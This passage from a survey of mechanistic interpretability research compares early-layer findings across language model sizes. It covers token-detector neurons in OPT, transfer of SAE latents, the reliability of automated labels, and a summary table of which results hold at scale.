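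Some kinds of features transferred more consistently than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to keep their structure but change their meaning. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" became "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed latents that respond to both sentences, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural, and latents that respond only to the first, such as one for food, as semantic. Between GPT-2 small and medium, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use most of their extra dimensions for more specific meanings.

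This is encouraging for base-level research, because much of what early layers represent is local and grammatical. But classifying latents as structural or semantic does not separate early features from late ones. A latent that responds only to "and" would usually count as structural, and one that responds only to "apples" as semantic, although both just identify a token.

A stitch between two models' first layers would also need a stricter test than these experiments used. A linear map from 512 dimensions, with a constant added, can match 513 arbitrary pairs of vectors exactly, and a few hundred tokens make up roughly half of ordinary English text. Two models with unrelated embeddings could therefore appear to match quite well. As with probes, the solution is to fit the map on some tokens and test it on others.

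### Token detectors from 125 million to 66 billion parameters

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) covers the widest range of model sizes of any study of early layers. They studied the MLP neurons of Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is often exactly zero, and it is clear whether the neuron is active. The method is harder to apply to GPT-2 and Pythia, whose activation function rarely gives an exact zero.

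Larger models had more token detectors. A neuron counted as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it responded to each of those tokens at least 95% of the time. The tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". The largest model had 5,351 of these neurons, which together detected over 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary. No single layer detected more than about 1,500 tokens, and each layer mostly detected tokens that the layers below it had not. Results for sequences of two and three tokens were similar, but the gap between small and large models was even larger.

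In models with 13 billion parameters or more, many detectors appeared in the first layer. In smaller models, the number of detectors rose over the early layers and then fell. So the bottom layer of a small model differs from that of a large one in more than size. Voita and colleagues think that a model with more neurons can dedicate some of them to particular words.

The detectors also help explain why token identity becomes harder to decode with depth. One neuron in the 66B model responded to forms of "weather". Its output raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow it, and lowered the score of "weather" itself. Over 80% of token detectors lowered the scores of the tokens that activated them. Since OPT uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, lowering a token's score also means subtracting some of its embedding from the residual stream. The model therefore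 removes part of the token's identity directly, as well as adding other information.

However, 5,351 detectors are only about 0.2% of the 66B model's roughly 2.4 million neurons. Many other neurons in the first half of the network never responded on more than 20 million tokens of varied text, and they made up over 70% of some layers in the largest model. Some may respond to patterns too rare to occur in the sample. A larger model therefore has more neurons that are easy to label, but also more that nobody can interpret.

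Some neurons track position by switching on and off over fixed ranges of positions, whatever the text. They were the most common type of positional neuron in models below 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models had none. The second layer of the 125M model has ten of them, with ranges that are shifted copies of one another and together cover every position. Voita and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on exact positions.

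However, a difference between sizes could partly reflect how far each model had got in its training. When they trained their own 125M model, the on-and-off neurons were absent after 50,000 and 150,000 batches but present by 300,000.

### How much of the model people understand

A larger model could contain all the structures found in a small one and still be less well understood, if it also contained many others. Gao and colleagues came closest to measuring the share people understand, but only for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They generated a simple explanation for each SAE latent by finding the shortest piece of text that activated it and checking which tokens in it did not matter. They then replaced each latent's real value with the value its explanation predicted, decoded the result, and ran the rest of GPT-2 from there.

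GPT-2's predictions, which would collapse if the explanations were worthless, were better than one would get from explaining only bigrams, and they improved further with larger dictionaries that had fewer active latents. This test penalizes explanations that are too broad or too narrow, and it gives one figure for a whole layer. Running it on the first layers of every Pythia model would show whether the share of a layer that people can explain falls with model size.

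Average label scores are a poor way to compare models of different sizes. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced automated labelling of neurons, scoring each label by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Gao and colleagues object that labels can score well even when they are too broad. One feature responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covered every "stop" still scored well. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because features become more specific, so scores may be more inflated for larger models.

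Later scores have been fairly steady across models. For the language-specific latents in Llama 3.2 1B, Andrylie and colleagues report median accuracies of 75% and 76% on two tests where chance is 50%. They note that earlier work found medians of 70% to 80% in various models. But large Pythia models with random weights also get good label scores, so a steady average does not show that people understand an equal share of each model. Gao and colleagues report that many of their latents, especially in GPT-4, still responded to a mixture of things.

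Labels also don't describe the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark divided this part into features absent from the dictionary, error that a linear function of the activation can predict, and the remaining nonlinear error. Only the absent features are an obvious reason to build a larger dictionary. When they optimized the latents' strengths for each activation instead of relying on the encoder, the SAE explained more of the variance, but the nonlinear error shrank only slightly. They studied a middle layer of a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. A similar breakdown for the first layers of a small model would show whether the floor in Gao and colleagues' formula exists there too.

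Greater width should, in principle, make features easier to separate. If $k$ features of strength 1 are active in random directions in $m$ dimensions, their overlaps add noise to the readout of any other feature, with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{k/m}.$$

With 32 active features, the noise is about 0.20 in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, and 0.06 in OPT-66B, which has 9,216. But if OPT-66B had 12 times as many active features, the noise would be 0.20 again. Nobody knows how the number of active features grows with model size. Gao and colleagues needed larger dictionaries for larger models, which suggests that this number grows, or at least that the total number of features does.

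### Which early-layer findings hold across sizes

The table lists the main early-layer findings, with "untested" for those that no comparison of sizes has checked at this depth.

| Finding | Models | In larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the first layer ruins predictions | GPT-2 and Pythia, 124M to 6.9B | Held |
| About 10 million weights reproduce bigram predictions | Pythia, 70M to 1B; GPT-2 small to large | Held |
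| Small groups of neurons detect compound words | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | Held |
| In split words, attention acts first and MLPs follow | Twelve models, from 410M up | Held, but the depth varied with position encoding |
| General detectors of one language are rare near the input | Llama 3.2 1B; Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Held |
| Neurons detect single tokens | OPT, 125M to 66B | Changed: more of them, and from the first layer |
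| Neurons mark exact ranges of positions | OPT, 125M to 66B | Changed: absent from the largest models |
| SAE labels fit trained models better than random ones | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | Changed: the gap narrowed |
| A linear map carries features between sizes | Pairs from Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 | Untested below the end of the base level |
| A first-layer head pairs up the halves of words | GPT-2 small | Untested |
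| Single-token latents fill much of the SAE dictionary | GPT-2 small | Untested in the first layers |
| J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third | GPT-2, and much larger models | Untested in a series that varies only in size |

Comparisons between model families can mislead, because the models differ in tokenizer, training data and position encoding as well as size. For example, Feucht and colleagues' token-erasure method worked much less well on Llama 3 8B than on Llama 2 7B, which is almost the same size but has a much smaller vocabulary. If Llama 3 had been ten times the size of Llama 2, the drop would have looked like an effect of scale.

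Unlike the next smaller and next larger OPT models, OPT-350M has no dead neurons and few token detectors, which are neurons that respond to only a handful of tokens. It also normalizes the vector after each attention and MLP block, whereas the other OPT models do so before. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that a seemingly minor design choice can strongly affect how easy a model is to interpret. Comparing only the 125M and 350M models could wrongly suggest that token detectors disappear as models grow.

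Pythia avoids most of these problems because its models share their tokenizer, position encoding and training text. But the models' shape does not change smoothly with size. Pythia-1B is twice as wide as Pythia-410M but has only 16 layers instead of 24. This might explain why Pythia-1B was an exception in both Heap and colleagues' label scores and Busigin and Pinter's early predictions of word assembly, or both exceptions might be due to chance. Each model from 14 to 410 million parameters has nine additional versions trained from different random starts, so researchers can check how much results vary by chance at those sizes.
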